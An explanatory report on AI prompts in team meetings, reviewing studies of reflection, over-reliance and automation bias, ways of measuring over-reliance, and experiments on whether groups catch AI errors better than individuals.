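# Over-reliance on AI prompts in collaborative work: effects on personal reflection and on relations between colleagues

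## How AI prompts enter a team's work, and one study that shows both risks

In this report, an AI prompt is a question, reminder, summary or suggestion that an AI system gives people, not the instructions they type into a chatbot. Meeting software and workplace chat tools now show AI prompts to whole teams, sometimes to save them work and sometimes to make them stop and think.

The practice raises two worries. People may think less for themselves because a machine has already picked out and summarized the main points. Colleagues may also trust each other less, clash more, or go quiet when a machine comments on their work in front of everyone. The first worry is close to over-reliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong, and to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. But it is broader than either, because people can stop thinking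 for themselves even when the machine is right.

### Where teams meet AI prompts

AI prompts can reach a team at almost any point in its week. In *What Does Success Look Like?*, Scott, Vanukuru and colleagues (2025) tested a chat assistant that asks people before a meeting what the meeting is for. The research system ReflecToMeet asks teammates to reflect between meetings.

Facilitator, a commercial AI agent in Microsoft Teams, is already available for meetings. Rustemeyer (2025) announced it that October in *Keep meetings focused and productive with Facilitator in Teams*. According to Microsoft's help page, Facilitator prompts participants to define goals if it finds no agenda, shows the topics with a timer, and produces notes and follow-up tasks. One person with a licence can turn it on, and everyone else from the organisation then sees its updates. So far it mostly keeps time and takes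 notes. *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (Microsoft, 2026), a notice to administrators, describes a feature planned from February 2027. When someone asks a factual question and nobody replies, Facilitator will search the web and answer in the chat. Microsoft expects this to happen less than once per meeting.

Feedback after one meeting can also become a prompt before the next. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent, "Emily", that talks privately with each person after a meeting and collects the feedback they agree to share. Before the next meeting, it passes the feedback on anonymously, asks the recipient to set a goal based on it, and then asks them to recall a time when they fell short of that goal. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy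 procedure, in which the discomfort of noticing the gap is supposed to change behaviour. In a laboratory study with 28 people in seven groups, speaking times became more balanced. At a small consulting firm, ten people used Emily over several weeks, mostly for private self-improvement. They did not want to disturb the hierarchy, and they could not tell how far to believe feedback from an unknown colleague. Emily ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would hold a better conversation, but it would not remove the doubt about anonymous feedback, because Emily withheld names by design.

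### Reflection, during the work and after it

Unlike a countdown timer, Emily and the prompts in most of the research on this subject are meant to make people reflect. Reflection means deliberately going back over one's thoughts or experience, or ahead over one's plans, to guide what one does next. Scott and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe it as happening in stages. A person notices something, tries to understand it by questioning it and looking at it from different sides, and then changes an opinion or a plan.

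In 1983 Donald Schön, a philosopher who studied how professionals work, distinguished reflection-in-action, which happens during an activity, from reflection-on-action, which happens afterwards. A project manager who realises halfway through a meeting that nobody has mentioned the deadline, and changes the order of topics, is reflecting in action. If she works out on the train home why the deadline never came up, she is reflecting on action. *The reflective practitioner*, a teaching text from the Scottish social-services charity Iriss, links reflection-in-action to surprise, when something unexpected happens and the professional tries something out on the spot.

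An AI prompt in the middle of a meeting supplies that surprise from outside. It points something out, and the team still has to understand it and act on it. Whether this helps depends on whether team members would have noticed it themselves, and on whether they keep noticing things after a year of weekly prompts.

### Two design choices and a dilemma

The six researchers who built the meeting-preparation assistant also studied prompts during meetings. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Scott and colleagues, 2025) separates two choices that any designer of such prompts has to make.

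AI systems can be designed to intervene more or less insistently. A passive prompt sits at the edge of the screen, where people can look at it or ignore it. An active prompt appears in front of them, and somebody has to answer or dismiss it. Critics of passive displays say that people do not start reflecting merely because information is in view. Active questions do get a response, but they interrupt people.

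The designer must also choose how much the system interprets for people. It can give them a conclusion (these are your goals, and this topic serves none of them), or ask a question and let the group draw the conclusion.

Long before chatbots, education researchers building computer tutors faced the problem of how much help to give, which they named the assistance dilemma. A tutor that gives too much help leaves the pupil nothing to work out, and one that gives too little leaves the pupil stuck. Chen and colleagues argue that in meetings, a system that interprets too much stops people from engaging with their own goals, while one that interprets too little overloads them, because they must make sense of the conversation as it happens. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies the dilemma to AI models that help with reasoning problems, and also treats when a model steps in and how much it reveals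 as separate questions.

One experiment provides evidence for the dilemma, although its participants were students working alone. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, a study with the same lead author, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had 30 students take notes on short lecture videos with three levels of help: the bare transcript, a short summary after each passage of speech, or finished, structured notes every minute or two. On a closed-book test straight afterwards, students averaged 13.88 points with the short summaries and 10.28 with the finished notes, with the transcript in between. When they could revise their answers with their notes open, they still scored higher with the summaries, averaging 15.29 against 12.12. Students nonetheless preferred the finished notes. They changed 8% of the AI-written points they pulled from these into their own notes, against 40% of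 the summaries.

The students who learned least had accurate notes, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in advance and the researchers checked against the lectures. Bad notes therefore do not explain this result, and a stronger model would probably not close the gap. Delay might explain part of it, since a summary arrived about every 15 seconds and the finished notes arrived much later.

### Testing a display and a question on real meetings

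For the meeting study, Chen and colleagues recruited 15 employees of one global technology company, 4 of them managers and 11 who managed nobody. All six researchers worked at the time for Microsoft, which sells meeting software. Each participant provided the recording and transcript of a meeting they had attended, with the consent of everyone in it. Some participants had attended the same meeting, so the study covered 12 meetings, each with 2 to 24 people.

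A reminder could have helped these meetings. Only 4 of the 12 groups had stated a goal. Discussions ran too long in 6 groups and went off target in 3. Junior people often noticed the drift but kept quiet, and one explained, "I didn't feel it was my place to bring it up."

The researchers built two prototypes on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The passive prototype was a sidebar display that nobody had to respond to. GPT-4 went through the transcript turn by turn and listed the topics on one side and the goals it inferred from the talk on the other. Coloured bands joined each topic to the goal it served.

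The active prototype displayed a question in two situations. If the group had set no clear goal within five minutes, it showed the current topic, a note that the intended result was unclear, and the question "What does success look like for this meeting?" If the discussion seemed to have wandered, it showed the current topic, the goal it had inferred, and the questions "Does the current discussion align well with the meeting goal?" and "What can we do to ensure the meeting is on track?"

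Everyone could then respond to the AI system's assessment by choosing "Vote for group reflection", "I agree, but skip group reflection", or "I disagree. We're on track, so no need for reflection". If a majority voted to reflect, the group would do so while the AI system listened and wrote a summary.

Chen and colleagues class the display as high in interpretation and the question as low, but the "low" label fits only loosely. Before asking about drift, the system had to infer what the meeting was for and whether the discussion had moved away from that purpose. The question then presented the inferred goal as fact, so a group could think carefully about the question and still measure itself against the wrong goal.

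The sessions were video calls of about an hour. A researcher had picked two or three clips of roughly five minutes from each meeting, at moments where the system had something to show. Participants tried both prototypes on their own clips, in varying order. They imagined they were back in the meeting and described what they would do. The software simulated the result of the vote and the summary of the discussion.

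### What happened to people's own thinking

The most telling contrast in the study is probably how people began thinking with each prototype. When given the question, 13 of the 15 first asked themselves what the meeting was trying to achieve. When shown the display, 10 of the 15 started by interpreting the goals GPT-4 had already listed, without first coming up with any of their own.

Six participants at first accepted the listed goals as an accurate account of their meeting and found discrepancies only after further questioning. One, for example, decided that a topic belonged under a different goal. They had attended the meetings they were judging, so they were unusually well placed to spot mistakes, yet they needed an interviewer's questions to do so, and ordinary meetings have no interviewer. These six cases do not give an error rate, because Chen and colleagues did not score the quality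 of GPT-4's output. It is therefore unknown how many of the other nine participants had a wrong goal in front of them, or how much the discrepancies would have mattered.

The display also prompted some people to think. Four used it to recognise digressions they had missed at the time, and four spotted goals that GPT-4 had left out.

Errors in the question drew the opposite reaction. Six of the 15 were quick to object when it was wrong or came at a bad moment. "Why is it asking me a wrong question?" one imagined saying. Another took a misreading by the AI system as a hint that they might not have spoken clearly enough. An interview cannot show whether that is useful reflection or a person blaming themselves for a fault in the software.

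There were practical complaints about both designs:

- Five people found the display too much to take in during a conversation, and six thought they would overlook or ignore it.
- Six found the questions too generic or missing something important. Four thought they would break the flow of the meeting, and five felt pressure to respond.
- Four complained that prompts arrived late, for instance a question about goals just after the group had settled them.
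- Seven doubted that either prototype could cope with every kind of meeting, above all those with no goal fixed in advance.

Eight people said they would welcome a prompt at the start of the meeting. One suggested about two-thirds of the way through, when a group knows what has gone wrong and still has time to fix it.

### What people expected between colleagues

Nine of the 15 thought the prototypes could help the team share responsibility for staying on track. Without them, someone had to interrupt, and usually either the manager did or no one did. Five people saw the AI system as a kind of mediator whose reminder no one would take personally. One described it as making the group reconsider a point "without anyone feeling attacked".

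But 6 of the 11 individual contributors feared that the question would expose them for straying off topic, and that the team would then think less of them. They talked about looking unprofessional and wasting other people's time. The display caused similar but milder discomfort. Four of the 11 worried that it would reveal how little they had contributed, and one said, "I needed to say more just to keep up."

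Going by the participant numbers that Chen and colleagues print beside each remark, at least three people voiced both the hope of a neutral mediator and the fear of exposure. The two are compatible because a reminder from an AI is not an attack by a colleague, but everyone sees it and knows who was talking when it appeared.

A different problem for the managers was who should decide whether to stop and reflect. Three of the four worried that junior members would have even less of a voice if managers alone decided, and two worried that the meeting would become hard to run if everyone decided. Four opinions are too few to estimate how common these worries are, but the dilemma is real.

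The participants' own remedies had drawbacks. Six wanted the AI system's question to go to the organiser first. This would spare the group an interruption, but it would also give the manager the control that three managers were uneasy about. Six asked for private prompts, and one of them said they would find it easier to admit that the AI system was right if nobody else could see the message. But a private message cannot start a conversation among the whole team. Nine thought voting was a safe way to ask for a team conversation, although some expected chaos in big meetings and awkward abstentions in low-energy ones. One participant proposed an anonymous button instead.

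### How much weight the study can bear

Everything the study reports about teams is a forecast. No participant's colleagues saw a prompt, no group voted, and nobody stopped a discussion to reflect. The remark about nobody feeling attacked describes an imagined scene rather than a memory. Chen and colleagues did not measure outcomes such as decision quality, share of speaking time, or trust. They used recordings because a live trial raises privacy problems and questioning people about their reactions during a meeting would disturb it. As a result, the study can show which reactions are plausible but not how often they occur. They also chose clips where the system had something to contribute, which hides how often it would have intervened for no good reason. The participants all came from a single company, and 11 of the 15 worked in research.

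A less obvious weakness is that the two prototypes differed in two ways at once. The display was unobtrusive and offered a lot of interpretation, while the question was insistent and offered little. Either difference could explain why people accepted the listed goals but argued with the questions. Separating the two effects would take two more prototypes, one that presents a conclusion insistently and one that shows a question unobtrusively.

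A system of late 2026 would infer goals more accurately than GPT-4 and react faster, which should prevent many of the generic or late questions. Choosing the right moment looks harder. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, collected 35 typed group conversations and asked the participants where a helpful factual message would have been welcome. They then had 15 AI models decide, turn by turn, when to post each message. The models chose a moment that someone in the group considered ideal 19.0% of the time, and the best model did so 32.8% of the time. Outsiders doing the same task reached 23.7%, so it is hard for people too. Nearly half of the models' choices came too early for everyone in the group. Where a model's reasoning was visible, it almost always gave relevance as the reason to post and almost never mentioned waiting. The right timing may be different for questions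 that call for reflection, but posting as soon as something is relevant would be at least as annoying with a question that stops the whole meeting.

Better models do not reduce the fear of exposure, because people can feel it even when the AI system is right. The fear might even grow, since an accurate question is harder to laugh off than a silly one.

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) shows that live trials with measured results are possible, at least for another kind of prompt. The researchers put an AI agent into the chats of teams of four or five baseball fans who were forecasting games. The agent looked up facts missing from the discussion and posted them without being asked. Teams with the agent had a 25% smaller error when predicting who would win and by how much, but did no better at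 predicting total runs. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company behind the agent, so an independent repeat would be welcome. People typed as many messages per minute with the agent as without it, which is some evidence that unrequested facts do not silence a group. That finding may not apply to prompts telling people they have wandered off topic, which Chen's participants dreaded.

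## What counts as over-reliance on advice and on a question

In the meeting study by Chen and colleagues, six people at first accepted GPT-4's list of goals. Whether they over-relied on it depends on the definition of over-reliance. Researchers use several, and two common measures can give rates of 25% and 55% for the same set of decisions. Both measure reliance on advice, so neither works well when the AI asks a question.

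### Reliance and its neighbours

Reliance on an AI system means acting on its output. Over-reliance means following its advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

All of these are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. Another customer might trust the adviser but turn down a recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

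Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for watching behaviour. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.22 between over-reliance and a scale that included questions about trust in the AI, so the scale accounts for about 5% of the variation in over-reliance.

Dependence means being unable to do a task without the tool. An accountant who accepts a spreadsheet's totals relies on the spreadsheet, but she depends on it only if she could not close the month's accounts without it. Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person, as people do when they put a deadline in a calendar instead of memorising it. This does no harm as long as the calendar is right. Anchoring means being overly influenced by the first figure or opinion one encounters. Either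 an AI system's estimate or one's own first guess can be the anchor, and in the second case anchoring makes people reject good advice.

Complacency is harder to define. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found no general agreement on what it is or how to measure it. Most accounts describe a sense of contentment and a failure to examine the evidence closely enough. But observers often infer this state of mind from the same errors it is supposed to explain.

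### Automation bias and its two errors

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition of automation bias, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error.

An omission error is missing something because an aid did not point it out, and a commission error is doing something wrong because the aid recommended or reported it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns clinicians about mistakes in prescriptions and found both kinds of error. Participants overlooked mistakes when no alert appeared, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing mistakes.

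A commission error can involve a whole organisation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how a faulty non-AI accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Those who used the system's figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

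Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the person is at fault and that training would fix the problem. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Its false alarms take time and attention to dismiss, so a tired reader may miss a cancer elsewhere on the image without having followed any advice. Some readers made more errors with the software even though they told the researchers they mistrusted it. The objection is a good one, because an omission error shows only that someone missed something with the aid present, and finding out why takes further work.

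### Two ways of counting

The older measure of over-reliance is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person's final decision matched that advice. The newer measure, from Schemmer and colleagues, requires a record of the person's first judgement, the AI advice and the final decision. It is the share of cases in which the person switched, counting only those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten took the older view, ten took the newer, and two took a third view centred on the technology's influence over the user.

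A hypothetical project manager judges whether each of 100 tasks will finish this week. The AI system is right about 80 of them.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Tasks | Older measure | Newer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
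| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Left out |

The manager over-relied in 11 of 20 cases (55%) by the older measure and in 3 of 12 (25%) by the newer one. The newer figure is lower because it leaves out the eight tasks in the last row, where the manager had already given the same wrong answer as the AI system before seeing its advice. The newer measure gives a higher rate of under-reliance, 8 of 24 (33%) compared with 8 of 80 (10%), because it leaves out the 56 tasks on which the manager and the AI system were both right from the start.

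Schemmer and colleagues report successes instead of failures. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that people keep after wrong advice, 9 of 12 in this example. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after right advice, 16 of 24 here. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. The researchers picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. People who saw advice without an explanation kept 72% of their right answers after wrong advice but corrected only 30% of their mistakes after right advice, so under-reliance was by far the bigger problem. People would probably accept more advice, both right and wrong, from a late-2026 model whose advice comes with fluent arguments.

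The newer measure has the advantage of separating people whom the AI system misled from people who would have erred anyway. But it cannot detect over-reliance in the last row. The manager might have looked again at some of those eight tasks if the AI system had not agreed, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement with an AI system's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can infer reliance when the first judgement and the advice coincide. Only a comparison with people who never saw the advice would show whether the agreement did harm.

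Asking people for their own judgement first also changes the situation. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions do not include this step, and that people may anchor on the guess they have just made. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this kind of procedure. Much of the evidence on over-reliance therefore comes from people who were required to think before they saw any advice, an opportunity that a prompt in the middle of a meeting does not give.

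There are yet other yardsticks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs of excessive reliance, and the manager shows one of them:

- People accept advice more often than it is right. The manager does, narrowly, with 83 acceptances for 80 correct pieces of advice.
- They accept wrong advice more readily than right advice. The manager accepts 55% of the wrong advice and 90% of the right.
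- Wrong advice spoils their right judgements more often than right advice repairs their wrong ones. For the manager the figures are 25% and 67%.

Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, when a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. The manager meets this standard, making 81 right decisions with the AI system's help, compared with 68 unaided and 80 by the AI system alone.

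Part of this disagreement is about whether to blame people for following wrong answers. If an AI system is right more often than a person, and its errors show no pattern the person could detect, the person's best policy is to follow it every time. A person who follows a wrong answer under that policy has been unlucky. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) allows for this by comparing people's performance with the best they could have achieved, given the information they had, by combining their own predictions with the AI system's.

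### Why accuracy and over-reliance can rise together

For yes/no decisions, the older measure leads to a short formula. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI system is right, *U* the share of its right advice that people reject, and *O* the share of its wrong advice that they follow. People who receive right advice decide correctly by following it, which accounts for *a*(1 − *U*) of all cases. People who receive wrong advice decide correctly by rejecting it, since there is only one other answer, and that accounts for (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*). Adding the two gives:

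accuracy = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*)

For the manager, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81, as in the table. With three or more possible answers, it gives only an upper limit, because someone who rejects a wrong answer can pick another wrong one.

If the manager cannot tell good advice from bad and follows a share *r* of it, then *U* is 1 − *r*, *O* is *r*, and the formula becomes (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*r*, which Schoeffer and colleagues also derive. For any AI system that is right more than half the time, accuracy rises with *r*. If the system is right 80% of the time and the manager goes from following half its advice to following 90%, accuracy rises from 50% to 74%, even though the manager is no better at spotting errors, and over-reliance rises from 50% to 90%.

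This happens with real people too. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students responded to 100 events in simulated flight tasks. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Those with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, against 83.7 for those without. But they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. By these averages, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed.

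Excessive trust does not explain the failures. The students put the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%.

By the same formula, when the AI system is 80% accurate, a one-percentage-point reduction in under-reliance offsets a four-point increase in over-reliance. At 95% accuracy, it offsets a nineteen-point increase. So the more accurate the system, the harder it is to tell from a team's results whether anyone is still checking its advice.

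### Over-relying on a question

These measures depend on the advice being either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied them on classification tasks with a fixed answer, and have hardly explored them for generated text. The measures fit questions even less well, because a question contains no recommendation that people could follow or reject. Teams can still rely on a question too heavily, by letting it settle something they should have settled themselves.

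A hypothetical team's AI system asks every Monday, "Are we on track for the launch date?" The plan sets the launch for 14 June to coincide with a trade fair, but somebody copied last year's date, and this year's fair opens on 4 June. Each Monday the team checks its tasks, finds them on schedule and correctly answers yes.

A team can go wrong here by accepting the question's hidden premise that 14 June is the right date. Because the date is in the system, members may assume that somebody checked it. This resembles a commission error, except that the team accepts a premise instead of following bad advice. A team that answers "no, we're a week behind" has also accepted the premise. The question about drift in Chen's prototype carried the same risk.

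A team can also overlook whatever the question does not mention. Nobody draws any conclusion about the date, because the question has turned everyone's attention to the tasks, and they would overlook a missing safety certificate in the same way. This is close to an omission error. To distinguish it from being misled by the question's premise, one could change the wording to "How is the work going?" If the team now notices the fair, the premise probably misled it. If people still talk only about tasks, the problem is where the question directs their attention.

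Waiting to be asked is different because the person has already noticed a possible problem. On Wednesday, a designer sees a poster for the fair and has a vague doubt about the date. Without the AI system, she would have mentioned it that afternoon. Instead she saves it for Monday, when the schedule usually comes up. That Monday the system asks about progress, and she lets it drop. Alberdi and colleagues describe something similar in breast screening, where a reader who might have recalled a borderline patient waits to see whether the computer marks the image. A team can test for this by switching the question off for a week and seeing whether anyone raises the schedule unprompted. Whether such waiting weakens the habit of reflecting is a separate question.

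Every question takes something for granted, and a team does not have time to contest every premise. It seems fair to speak of over-reliance only if the premise was wrong or the question left out something important, and the team could have found this out. If the organisers had not yet announced the new dates, the team was unlucky. If the team would have kept the wrong date without any AI system, the question did not cause the mistake, just as the AI system did not cause the manager's eight errors in the last row of the table.

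Existing measures can capture acceptance of a premise if the researcher treats the premise as the advice. If the premise is "the launch date is 14 June", the researcher would ask each member for the right date before and after the question. Both measures then work as usual. If the researcher scored the team's reply to the question instead, the team would get full marks even if it had accepted a wrong date.

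A count of omission errors can capture what a team ignores, which neither of the other measures does. In Skitka's design, researchers plant events that the aid will not mention, then compare people with and without the aid. Someone must decide in advance which omissions count, which is easy with six events on an instrument panel and much harder with a product launch.

There is no standard measure of waiting to be asked. The closest substitute is a record of how much people check. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, used the time people spent, their clicks and the pages they visited. These indicators can give conflicting results. In the first task, people whom the researchers had alerted to system errors spent less time on the second level of the data than the control group (121 seconds on average against 234) but clicked more often (33 times against 28).

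This checking also happens after a prompt arrives, whereas waiting for prompts shows in what people do beforehand. Measuring that waiting takes weeks of observation, and Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure one-off interactions. For the Monday team, it would be useful to count the doubts people raise between Tuesday and Friday, both before the AI system is introduced and some months after.

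## Whether groups catch AI errors better than individuals

Most of the over-reliance figures above come from people who decided alone. In a team, several people see the same AI prompt, so one of them might catch a mistake that the others miss. Researchers have tested this since the late 1990s, and their results conflict. The results seem to depend largely on whether people form an opinion before they see the machine's answer and whether anyone in the group can tell that the answer is wrong.

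### More eyes, or more people to leave it to

Groups may catch more AI errors than individuals, partly because one person can notice a mistake that another misses. If two people working alone each overlook 30% of an AI system's mistakes, and their oversights are independent, both will miss only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). People may also try harder when others are present. Skitka, whose report for NASA described the flight-task experiment above, cites a 1920 study in which 93% of people thought of more word associations beside others than alone.

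The arithmetic holds only if everyone checks as carefully as they would alone, their oversights are unrelated, and whoever spots the mistake speaks up and persuades the rest. There are reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

People often make less effort when a group shares a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka describes work by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, which is somewhat like watching an AI system for rare mistakes.

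Shared responsibility could explain some of this. Someone who expects a colleague or the AI system to catch a mistake has less reason to look for it, and will take only part of the blame if it gets through. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when parties decide one after another and each contributes meaningfully, responsibility must in some cases fall on more than one of them. Experiments would be needed to show whether people check less carefully when they share responsibility.

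People who have just read the same AI answer are also likely to miss some of the same mistakes, and a person who does notice one may give way to the others. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put senior and junior members in the same groups, and final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Groups without senior members can also fail to use what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), only 32.6% of groups without AI help agreed on the right job candidate, although their members held the relevant facts between them. An AI facilitator raised this to 56.5%.

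Two colleagues who disagree can also end the argument by accepting an AI system's answer, so that neither has to give in to the other.

### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared 96 students working in pairs with 48 working alone. They did the same simulated flight tasks as Skitka's 80 solo students, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. The automated aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

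In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Adding a second person made no measurable difference. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If a lone person misses about 31% of such events, and a co-pilot watches just as well and independently, a pair should miss about 10%. With 48 crews and 48 solo participants, an improvement that large would have been hard to miss, although a small one could have gone unnoticed. The multiplication problems probably account for some of the shortfall, since the co-pilot was watching only part of the time. This divided attention is realistic, because people in meetings also take notes and answer messages.

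Skitka also tested three kinds of training. People taught only that they could check the aid against the instruments averaged 3.84 commission errors, and those taught that they must check averaged 3.31. Those taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error averaged 2.59, the only significant improvement. No training reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid misses an event, they have no cue to look at the instruments.

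For half of the participants, the aid added the word "Verify" to every instruction, but this had no effect on either kind of error. This is discouraging for prompts meant to make people think, although a word repeated on every message is probably easier to ignore than most prompts.

A parallel simulation at NASA also found automation bias in crews of two professional pilots, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

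Some evidence suggests that responsibility matters more than the number of people involved. In Skitka's earlier experiment with people working alone, those who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. Mosier, Skitka and Heers similarly found that pilots flying with computerised displays double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors if they felt accountable for how they worked with it. But the experimenters' own attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. *Check the box!* cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. So feeling responsible probably helps, but telling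 people that they are responsible does not always make them feel it.

The aid in these experiments followed a script, and the participants knew that the instruments beside it were always right. A language model from late 2026 would make fewer errors than this aid, but a second reader checking its summary of a client's history would usually have no equally reliable source to compare it with.

### Groups that followed a risk score

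In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 crowdworkers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Of these, 93 decided alone and 233 in 92 groups of two or three. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that courts in many US states have used. After eight practice cases with feedback, each person or group judged six more, with a bonus of $0.40 for each correct answer. Group members were strangers who appeared as animal avatars, discussed each case by typing, and had to agree on one answer.

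| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Final answer correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Independent agreement with COMPAS does not explain these rates, since people in a pilot study who did not see its predictions agreed with them only 42.3% of the time.

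Many groups began their discussion with the algorithm's prediction. One opened with "I agree with the machine prediction." The software encouraged this by starting every chat with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that announced the prediction. Some groups spent the whole discussion on whether the prediction was reasonable, others used it to support an opinion they had already given, and some never mentioned it.

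COMPAS also served as a tiebreaker when one group disagreed about whether a defendant who had stolen a car would reoffend. One member thought he possibly would but was not sure, and another thought he would not. Nobody in this exchange had offered a reason to believe COMPAS, but the third member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

In another group, an objection succeeded. The first speaker thought the case could go either way and noted that the model predicted a new offence. A second member disagreed with the model because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The other two immediately agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept an AI system's answer when everyone holds a weak opinion and the opinions differ, and overrule it when one member is sure. Consistent with this, people who rejected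 a wrong prediction rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 in groups and 3.81 alone.

At the end, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit or blame for each decision on a pie chart. Chiang and colleagues scored each share relative to an equal split, with 1 meaning an equal share. For correct decisions, people gave themselves 1.10 when they had worked alone and 1.01 in groups, while COMPAS's credit rose from 0.89 to 0.96. For wrong decisions, the scores did not differ significantly between individuals and groups, so group members did not shift extra blame onto COMPAS. But an equal share was a half for someone working alone and a third for someone in a group, who could also blame teammates. The scoring therefore adjusts for the smaller share of responsibility each person has in a group, which is the main concern of the argument about shared responsibility.

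Groups' accuracy did differ less by race. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate, even though COMPAS's mistakes were biased against Black defendants.

Chiang and colleagues also looked at cognitive diversity, meaning how differently a group's members thought about the task. Before the main experiment, each person had judged eight defendants alone, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge swayed them. The 13 most diverse groups matched COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but were no more accurate. They also rated a Black defendant as much less likely to reoffend than an otherwise identical white one. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small and exploratory comparison. Group size may also explain part of these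 differences, because a group counted as diverse only if every two members differed, which is easier for a pair than for a trio.

### When it pays to follow the AI system more

Compared with individuals, these groups accepted an extra 13 percentage points of the right advice and an extra 15 points of the wrong advice. Whether that is a good trade depends on *a*, the share of cases in which the AI system is right. By the accuracy formula for yes/no decisions, groups do better when

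0.13*a* > 0.15(1 − *a*)

and this is true when *a* is greater than 0.15/0.28, or about 54%. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases that Chiang and colleagues drew from. The experiment therefore took place almost exactly where the gain and the loss cancel out, which is a good reason for the lack of a significant difference in accuracy.

If the rates in the experiment stayed the same with better systems, groups would pull ahead:

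| AI system is right | Individuals correct | Groups correct | Extra wrong advice that groups follow, per 100 cases | Extra right advice that groups accept, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 56.7% | 56.1% | 56.9% | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 59.8% | 67.2% | 3.0 | 10.4 |
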